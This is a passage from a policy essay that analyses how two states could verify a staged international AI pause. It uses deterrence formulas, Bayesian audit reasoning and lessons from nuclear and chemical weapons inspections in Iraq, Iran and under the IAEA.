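Schelling's remedy works best when every step is small, and in this pause the last step is the largest. A and B could shrink it by sealing their weights instead of deleting them. If B could unlock its models within days of catching A, A's gain from cheating in stage 4 might be 2 instead of 16, and a detection rate of 33 per cent would be enough to deter it. Open-weight models also reduce the gain, because a secretly kept model is only as valuable as its lead over models anyone can download. Staging the pause therefore makes sense if cheaters tend to be impatient or if B can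 recover quickly. If A is patient and deletion is final, the early stages may give B unwarranted confidence.

### Leaders and laggards

On 26 September 2026, after his Washington summit with Xi, Trump explained why he didn't want to share more about AI with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more.

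This is reasonable if the lead is both large and lasting. Daley (2026) makes the same point in general terms in *Proving the Negative*, the War on the Rocks article about the test-ban inspections. A state that expects its lead to become permanent gains nothing from monitoring that would warn its rival, though the rival might welcome it. Monitoring suits both sides only if neither expects a small lead to last.

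A leader that doubts its lead will last has a reason to want a freeze, which would preserve the gap. It has much less reason to want a rollback, because it would have to delete more than the laggard. The laggard has more reason to want a rollback, which would narrow the gap, than a freeze, which would keep it in second place. Both states may therefore say they want a pause but mean different stages of it.

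Trump's position has since become less clear. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), he warned at the Shenzhen talks on 19 November that regulation could hamper innovation. The next day he said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

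China's president, Xi Jinping, sounds more cooperative. In July, he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", DW reported. In Shenzhen, he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

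Neither of these remarks offers inspectors anything. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarises the July speech in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), listing openness among Xi's principles, along with AI that is "secure and controllable". But openness here means spreading the technology, for instance through 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. A state that is behind benefits from that kind of openness. Xi's speeches don't show whether he would let American inspectors into Chinese data centres.

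China's aims in earlier talks are better documented. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to the first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, to discuss extreme risks, while China brought diplomats who hoped to get export controls lifted. Carnegie argues that the United States should refuse any deal that trades chips for safety commitments.

One reason to consider such a trade, in the inspection game, is that a state can't be threatened with losing something it doesn't have. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on the advanced chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad. If $G$ is 4 and these controls have already cut China's possible loss from 4 to 1, the detection rate needed to deter it rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Selling chips to China would be a poor remedy, because it would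 keep them after breaking the agreement and could use them to break out faster. Renting out computing power would be better, since the owner could switch it off.

Leaders and laggards have different things to gain and lose, so the same inspections may deter one and not the other. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) studies this problem for nuclear inspectors, who must divide limited resources among several states. Sending more inspectors to the state more tempted to cheat would be efficient, but that state would probably call it discrimination.

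### Companies, staff and auditors

A company inside A has a different $G$ from A's government. It can't sell access to a forbidden model without customers noticing, so it would gain mainly from using the model in its own research or from a head start when the pause ends. It also has more to fear, because A's government can fine it, close it or prosecute its managers. This assumes the government wants to catch the company. If the government is helping it hide the model, the company's expected loss may be close to zero.

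An employee who reports a hidden model will suffer personally, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Small changes in these incentives can matter when many people know the secret. If each of 100 staff has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. At 3 per cent each, the figure is 95 per cent. For a project with ten staff, the same change raises the chance only from 10 to 26 per cent, so a government planning to hide something has good reason to keep the team small.

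Auditors who want the next contract have a reason to please whoever awards it. The best evidence comes from an experiment on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

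A central fund would remove the auditors' motive to please A, but they could still want to please B, or to keep finding suspicious things so that their agency survives. The repeat measurements help because they can expose false accusations as well as false passes. But while a pollution inspector can measure the same chimney again, a second team that fails to find a hidden drive can't show that the first team was right.

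### Iraq's honest denial

Iraq shows what can happen when a state gives up its weapons in a way nobody can check. After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and to destroy them under international supervision. Iraq declared some of them. That summer it destroyed many of the rest with no inspectors present, and it didn't admit this until March 1992.

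Until July 1995, Iraq also denied that it had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme. It admitted the programme when inspectors confronted it with evidence. In August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had put biological agents into bombs and missiles, and gave inspectors hundreds of thousands of pages of documents it had withheld. Kamel told UN officials that he had ordered the destruction of all the weapons. By then, Iraq had lied so often that even its true statements had little credibility.

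When inspectors returned in late 2002, Iraq said it had no chemical or biological weapons left. Their leader, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in January 2003 that the records didn't settle the matter. An Iraqi air force document implied that Iraq had used 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, which left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. Iraq also said it had made 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991, but it had no convincing evidence that it had done so. In early 2003 it dug up fragments of old bombs and proposed measuring how much anthrax it had poured into the ground. Blix replied that even a good measurement would be open to interpretation.

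The United States and its allies invaded that March. The denial turned out to be essentially true. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The group found some old abandoned shells but no sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons.

Accounts still differ on why Iraq didn't do more to prove it had disarmed. The Iraq Survey Group thought Saddam wanted to satisfy the UN while leaving Iran unsure whether he still had weapons. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran learning of Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer puts less weight on deliberate bluffing. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), she argues that Iraqi leaders feared that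 admitting past lies would bring more punishment rather than relief, and that they also struggled to make their own officials cooperate.

A may want B to suspect that it has something in reserve, especially if A has another rival that hasn't joined the pause. And if B responds to every late disclosure by demanding more inspections, A's officials will learn to disclose less.

False accusations also weaken deterrence directly. If an honest party has a probability $f$ of suffering the same loss $L$, the detection rate that makes hiding unprofitable becomes

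$$d > \frac{G+fL}{G+L}.$$

Suppose a party gains 1 if it hides capability without being caught and loses 4 if it is punished. If $f$ is the chance that it is punished even though it complied, the chance of detection needed to deter hiding rises from 20 per cent when $f$ is zero to 60 per cent when $f$ is one half. No penalty can deter a party that expects the same treatment whether or not it complies.

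An AI developer could easily end up in Iraq's position without having lied. Companies delete old checkpoints all the time to save space, and few would have recorded each deletion well enough to satisfy a hostile inspector ten years later. A and B should start keeping such records before the pause, and should agree on what evidence they will accept for older deletions. From then on, A should delete nothing important unless B's auditors are watching.

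### Who profits from an accusation

B may accuse A of cheating without believing that it is. B can use a challenge inspection to see inside A's laboratory, and an unresolved accusation as an excuse to delay its own next step. If B risks little by accusing A, it will do so often, and other states will learn little from each accusation. Suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that A is cheating, and that B would accuse A 90 per cent of the time if it were and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. An accusation should then raise their estimate only to 27 per cent.

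The two governments already trade accusations. In April, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called American claims about the theft of AI companies' intellectual property "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models, as The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports. Some of these claims may be true, but no body that both governments accept can examine the evidence.

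Proposals to slow down attract suspicion on both sides. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, he also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips" to China. The state-run Global Times described his essay as a plan to contain China. In the US, the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank sceptical of arms control for AI, argues that China benefits from slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. People on both sides can therefore present a pause as the other side's trick, and every ambiguous audit finding would help them do so.

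Daley draws a similar lesson from nuclear testing. A state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but this is difficult and might leave other traces. Opponents of a test ban assumed that everything would go right for a cheater and concluded that nobody could verify a ban, while supporters stressed the difficulties. Daley expects opponents of AI limits to propose impossible standards of proof and present them as engineering requirements. Trying to meet those standards would require more intrusive inspections, which would alarm the inspected side and give opponents of the limits there an argument. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, blames "domestic politics that punish compromise" for part of the collapse of nuclear arms control.

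Some opponents will be sincere, and some of their objections will be correct. One way to identify these is to ask for a test. If somebody claims that A could hide training from a power meter, a joint team can try it on a real cluster and report how often it works.

B should also face a penalty for a groundless accusation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the executive council can stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous or abusive, and it can consider charging the accuser for an abusive one. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so underuse has been a bigger problem than abuse. A small penalty, such as losing one inspection from next year's quota, would discourage accusations made without evidence while leaving B willing to act on a real suspicion.

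### Amnesties and rewards

If A has hidden something and regrets it, an amnesty gives it a way back. A will confess if confessing costs less than it expects to lose by staying silent, which is

$$dL - (1-d)G.$$

Suppose A left some chips off its first declaration. With a gain of 1, a loss of 4 and a 50 per cent chance of discovery, A loses 1.5 on average by staying silent, so it will confess if the penalty for a late declaration is smaller than that. If A instead kept a model in stage 4, with a gain of 16, the same loss and a 10 per cent chance of discovery, it gains 14 on average by staying silent. A won't give that up for forgiveness alone, so an amnesty can supplement good detection but can't replace it.

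Amnesties are more useful for honest mistakes. In 2002 Albania, which had already joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent left over from its communist period. It declared the stock, accepted American help and finished destroying it in 2007. If Albanian officials had expected punishment, they might have been tempted to hide the stock.

A party that can always confess without penalty has less to fear from hiding. A could keep unreported chips until it heard that auditors were coming, then declare them. To prevent this, A and B could allow corrections without penalty for the first few months and penalize later ones, with an exception for copies that a party can show it forgot. Confessing after an inspection team has asked to visit should reduce the penalty little or not at all.

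Since 1993 the US Justice Department has given automatic immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation begins. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month, because each member worried that another would confess first. The same rule could work in a pause if several companies or laboratories were hiding something together, but it wouldn't work on a government acting alone.

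If B paid A for each copy of the model weights it surrendered, A could make extra copies, so it makes more sense to pay people for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in large cases. The American tax authorities paid the banker Bradley Birkenfeld \$104 million for exposing how UBS helped clients evade tax, but he had served a prison sentence for his own part in it, and few engineers would inform on those terms.

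Protecting informants is harder than paying them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars large AI developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report serious dangers to their managers or the authorities. It doesn't cover an employee who reports to a foreign inspector. If A's government runs the hidden programme, it may treat such a report as treason, and only an offer to move the informant's family abroad would give much protection.

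In November 2002, a UN resolution allowed inspectors to interview Iraqi scientists outside Iraq and to take their families along. Many scientists would speak only with an Iraqi official present, and no interviews had taken place abroad by the time the war began. Their reluctance looked like evidence of concealment, although they had no hidden weapons to reveal.

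## Deciding whether the next stage may begin

After each stage, A and B each have to decide whether their remaining doubts about the other are small enough to begin the next stage. They should agree in advance how they will use the auditors' findings.

### What a clean audit is worth

The earlier formula for a clean audit left out false alarms. To include them, suppose B begins with a 20 per cent suspicion that A is hiding something, the auditors detect hiding 70 per cent of the time, and they raise a false alarm about an honest party 10 per cent of the time. All these figures are illustrative. A party that is hiding something then gets a clean result 30 per cent of the time and an honest one 90 per cent of the time, so after one clean audit B's suspicion should be

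$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 7.7\%.$$

An honest party is three times as likely as a cheater to pass an audit, so each further clean audit divides the odds that the party is cheating by three, if the audits are independent.

| Clean audits so far | B's suspicion if audits are independent | B's suspicion if they share one blind spot | Chance that an honest party would have had a false alarm by now |
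|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 7.7% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 7.7% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 7.7% | 34% |

The more B could lose from the next step, the lower its suspicion that A is cheating must be before it goes on. If B gains 1 unit from going on when A is honest and loses 3 when A is cheating, it should go on only if its suspicion is below 25 per cent, or 1/(1 + 3). If the next step is deletion and B would lose 50, the limit is about 2 per cent. One clean audit would be enough for the smaller step, but deletion would require three independent ones.

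B also needs a separate figure for each hiding place, especially for kept weights. If auditors find a kept copy 10 per cent of the time, and report one 10 per cent of the time when none exists, honest parties and cheaters pass equally often. B's suspicion about kept weights then stays at 20 per cent, however many audits A passes.

### Repeating a method or adding another

A detection rate of 70 per cent can mean that each cheater has a 70 per cent chance of being found at every audit. It can also mean that 70 per cent of cheaters hide things where the auditors can see them, while the other 30 per cent use a place the auditors never look, such as an unplugged drive. A single audit would have the same detection rate in both cases. But in the second case, cheaters who pass once will pass every time, so B learns nothing new about them from later audits.

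Suppose that after the first clean audit, B uses a weaker method, such as staff interviews. This method finds only 40 per cent of violations, but it works as well in the first method's blind spot as elsewhere. If it has the same false alarm rate and also finds nothing, B's suspicion falls from 7.7 to 5.3 per cent. Repeating the stronger method three times would have left it at 7.7 per cent. Harack and colleagues likewise recommend combining verification tools so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses, because all are imperfect.

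A and B can check whether two methods find different things by having a test team hide items on purpose. For example, if the team hides 20 copies of a harmless model and the main method finds 14, a second method is useful only if it finds some of the remaining six. A method that finds just three copies, all among those six, is therefore more useful than one that finds eight copies the main method already found.

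Repeating the same audits is still useful, because A may start cheating after a clean audit or make a mistake it didn't make before. The auditors should therefore keep using the old methods and spend any extra money on different ones.

### False alarms in an honest pause

An honest party has a 34 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in four audits. Two honest parties undergo eight audits between them, which raises the chance to 57 per cent. If either side left the pause at the first alarm, the pause would collapse more often than not, even if nobody cheated.

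An alarm at the first audit should raise B's suspicion from 20 to 64 per cent. That is serious, but more than a third of the parties in A's position would still be innocent. After two independent clean audits, the same alarm would raise B's suspicion only from 2.7 to 16 per cent.

B could require alarms from two different methods before it treats A as a violator. If the methods are independent and equally good, both would wrongly flag an honest party only 1 per cent of the time at each stage, or about 4 per cent over four stages. But both would catch a cheater only 49 per cent of the time. It therefore makes sense for B to investigate and wait after one alarm, and to penalise A only if a different method confirms the violation.

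Alarms can also share a cause. If an unusual cooling system at one of A's sites makes the power readings look like training, four alarms from the power meter are hardly better evidence than one.

### How much matters, and how soon

Nuclear safeguards formally aim to detect the diversion of significant quantities of material in time, and to deter it through the risk of early detection. Inspectors don't try to account for every gram. Cochran (2005) explains in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that an advisory group proposed numbers in 1977 for the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false alarm probability. A and B also need to agree on a number for each of these.

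The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn that material into metal bomb parts if everything else were ready. The table compares these times with the detection goals that Cochran lists for states where inspectors have not ruled out undeclared activities.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
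|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran points out that a state with metal could finish its bomb parts well before the one-month goal. He considers the conversion time realistic because he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even a month would be too short for diplomacy, because IAEA staff must first report to their board, which must then report to the UN Security Council. He also argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about an eighth of their current size.

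For a pause, the significant quantity is the smallest capability a party would need to keep to do what the pause forbids. Detection is timely if B can find that capability and respond within the breakout time. At the rates used earlier, the resulting standards differ greatly between hiding places.

| What A has kept | Smallest amount that matters | Time A needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, if the limit is $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | About 40,000 H100-equivalents | 1 year |
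| Chips, if the limit is $10^{24}$ FLOP | About 80 H100-equivalents | 1 year |
| An unlearned trillion-weight model | One copy and 16 H100s | About 3 days of retraining |
| A forbidden trillion-weight model | One copy and 13 to 16 H100s | Hours or days |

The chip figures apply if B wants a year's warning, and the limits would have to fall as training methods improve. At the earlier rate of one halving every eight months, a limit of 40,000 chips would fall to 5,000 in two years.

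A small percentage error can also hide a significant quantity when the total is large. Cochran gives the example of a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel and can measure it only to within 0.5 to 1 per cent. A pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of fuel a year handles about 800 kg of plutonium, so the error is 4 to 8 kg, and 8 kg is one significant quantity. A's chip census has the same problem. If A and B each scrapped half their chips, the same percentage error would hide only half as many chips.

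The IAEA also distinguishes between taking a significant quantity all at once and taking it in small amounts. A could remove 500 chips a month, too few to stand out in any one count, and have 20,000 after 40 months. To catch this, auditors have to compare each count with the original declaration as well as with the previous count.

### The Iran deal's one-year target

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set limits for a whole country in this way. Before the deal, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), and American officials estimated that it could produce enough material for a bomb in two to three months. The deal let Iran enrich uranium with about 5,000 centrifuges and keep up to 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. These limits were meant to extend this breakout time to at least a year.

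The year had to be long enough for both detecting a violation and responding to it. Iran could dispute access to a suspicious undeclared site for up to 24 days. Restoring UN sanctions could take another 65 days, including the dispute procedure. That left about nine months for inspectors to notice a violation and other governments to make Iran stop.

A and B can do the same calculation for chips. Suppose A could finish a forbidden run in 12 months, and B needs four months to investigate and respond effectively. The auditors then have to find the run within eight months of its start. A yearly audit would be too late if A began just after the previous one. Audits every four months would give the auditors two chances to find the run in time, and if each has an independent 70 per cent chance of success, they would find it 91 per cent of the time. But three audits a year would also give an honest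 party a 27 per cent chance of a false alarm each year.

If A has kept weights, even daily audits could come too late, so B has to rely on limiting how many copies A can run or on being able to restore its own models.

The Iran deal failed despite good inspections. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its main limits, but the United States withdrew in May 2018 anyway. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2022 American officials put the breakout time at weeks. Iran had stored its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them, and it learned to run better ones, which nobody could undo. B can learn from a clean audit that it is safe to continue, but either government may still decide not to.

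### After an unclear finding

The IAEA grades its unclear findings. A discrepancy is an inconsistency in the records, which may have an innocent cause. An anomaly is more serious and includes signs of tampering, refusal of access, or failure to reach an inspection goal for any reason. Including such failures is useful for a pause, because auditors can report, without accusing anyone of cheating, that they couldn't do their work.

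The draft by Scher and colleagues sets out how a dispute escalates. Its Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China.

| Step | What happens in the draft | Time limit | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The suspected party acknowledges the concern, then explains | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | Nobody, though the explanation may be worthless |
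| Challenge inspection | Inspectors whom both sides have approved enter the site, at most 20 times a year in each country | Access within 24 hours of the council's call | Any council member |
| Penalties | Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, or a call for sanctions | None | Any council member |
| Protective Actions | Sabotage, seizure or military strikes, as a last resort | None | Nobody in advance; the council reviews them afterwards |

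Five days is half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for clarification, but Scher and colleagues think even five days may be too long. It would certainly be too long for the draft's own limit on training, because the 20,000 chips that A's census could have missed would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 35 hours, an hour before A had to acknowledge the question.

The right to block is a bigger weakness. The council decides by consensus, so if A and B are its two members, A can stop an inspection of its own site and any finding that it broke the rules. B could then only ask for an explanation or take drastic action alone. The Iran deal avoided a similar problem by making UN sanctions return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. A and B could likewise agree that a challenge inspection goes ahead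 unless both of them, or a large majority of a wider council, object.

A staged pause also lets B delay the next stage, a milder response that the draft lacks. An alarm could trigger a hold that expires after 30 days unless the follow-up has found something, so that B can't use a weak suspicion to delay forever. The draft has a similar rule for urgent changes to its technical limits. The head of its technical body can make these changes at once, but they lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them.

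Suppose two independent audits of A find nothing, but then a power meter at one of A's data centres shows what looks like training. B's estimate of the probability that A is training in secret rises from 2.7 to 16 per cent, and B delays the next stage. Within five days, A explains that engineers were testing repaired chips and hands over the logs. Inspectors visit the site the next day. If inspectors detect real training nine times in ten and never raise a false alarm, a clean visit lowers B's estimate to 1.9 per cent, and B can end the delay.

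Suppose cheaters would refuse the visit 60 per cent of the time and honest parties 10 per cent of the time, perhaps to protect military secrets. If A refuses, B's estimate of the chance that A is cheating rises from 16 to 54 per cent. That is enough to extend the delay and demand other evidence, such as a visit under stricter managed access, but hardly enough for sanctions.

Sanctions work slowly and don't always succeed. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions. B should therefore impose them early if it has good evidence and a long breakout time, and shouldn't count on them at all against a kept model.

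B can also reverse its own steps, such as by restarting its training runs. This threat helps to deter A, but Scher and colleagues expect superintelligence to be fatal whoever builds it, so they want states to stop the violator instead of joining it. Under their draft, a state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, even if it is leaving because another state cheated. Someone who fears a rival's advantage more than the technology itself will want B to keep the right to restart.

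Scher and colleagues mention some ways to make leaving harder. Each side could have a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or states could put their data centres in third countries. A switch would let B respond within minutes of catching A, before A could do much with a kept model on its declared chips. But it wouldn't reach hidden chips, and A would have to trust B not to use it after a false alarm or at the start of an unrelated war.

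### Steps that can be undone come first

Until stage 4, B can undo most of its steps within hours or days if it has acted on a mistaken audit. But it might never get its chips back from a monitored site in a third country.

Suppose again that B would lose 50 units if it deleted its models while A was cheating. If B deleted them first, when it thought there was a 20 per cent chance that A was cheating, its expected loss would be 10 units. If it waited until two independent audits had found no cheating, that chance would be 2.7 per cent and the expected loss about 1.4 units. B loses much less if it is wrong about A during the reversible stages, and it can learn from the audits that follow them before it takes the larger risk.

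Waiting also has drawbacks. While A and B keep their models, someone may steal the weights, and either side can leave the pause with its full capabilities. Reversible limits also give less warning than permanent ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them might add a decade or more to the time a violator needs. They still chose to keep the chips and monitor them, because they weren't convinced that the longer warning was worth the loss of useful AI.

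The case for waiting also weakens as the audits accumulate. Going from three independent clean audits to four lowers the expected loss from deletion by only about 0.3 units, which may be less than another year's risk of theft. If all the audits share a blind spot, more audits of the same kind will leave the expected loss at about 3.8 units, so B should pay for a different method or seal its weights.

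### What auditors may truthfully write

Nuclear inspectors choose their words according to how much they could check. In one round of conclusions, described by the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful activities. For 60 others, where it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared material, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful activities. It used the same limited wording for 45 countries that had not accepted the Additional Protocol's wider inspection rules.

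A statement about "declared" material can be true but badly misleading. Until 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq mostly checked declared nuclear material, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at undeclared sites. Discoveries like this led the IAEA to start a programme in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete. The IAEA drew its first conclusion about all the nuclear material in a country in 1999.

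Even the stronger conclusion depends on an absence of evidence. The IAEA draws it only after finding no indications that the state diverted declared material, misused declared sites, or had undeclared material or activities anywhere. Concluding from this that all material remains in peaceful activities is therefore a judgement. It may be a good one where inspectors have long experience and the forbidden activity leaves traces. Auditors who find no sign of a copied file have much less reason to conclude that none exists.

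Auditors can instead report how well their methods work. If a test team hid 30 copies and the auditors found 21, the measured detection rate is 70 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 85 per cent. With the same 20 per cent starting suspicion and 10 per cent false alarm rate, a 70 per cent detection rate would put B's suspicion at 7.7 per cent after one clean audit, but the plausible range of detection rates would put it anywhere from 4 to 12 per cent.

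The auditors shouldn't report that final figure, because it depends on how suspicious each reader was beforehand. A government that started at 50 per cent would still be at 25 per cent after the same audit, and one that started at 5 per cent would be below 2 per cent. The auditors can give both governments the detection and false alarm rates, and each can use them to calculate its own figure.

After A's deletion in stage 4, an honest report might read:

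> We watched A erase or shred every drive on its list. We searched the records of all declared data centres, interviewed 400 staff, and found no evidence of a kept copy. In trials, these methods found 21 of 30 copies hidden on working machines and none of the 10 hidden on unplugged drives. A did not let us enter two military sites, and we have no view on what they contain. We cannot state that no copy exists.

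A minister may want to shorten this finding to "A has no copies left". To make that harder, the auditors should put its limits next to it in the summary, not in an appendix.

A frank report also has a drawback, because A learns from it that unplugged drives are a safe place to hide things. The auditors could publish only the overall detection rate and give the breakdown by hiding place to B alone. For audits of B, they would give the breakdown to A alone. A would still guess some of the weak points, but it would have to rely on those guesses without seeing the trial results.
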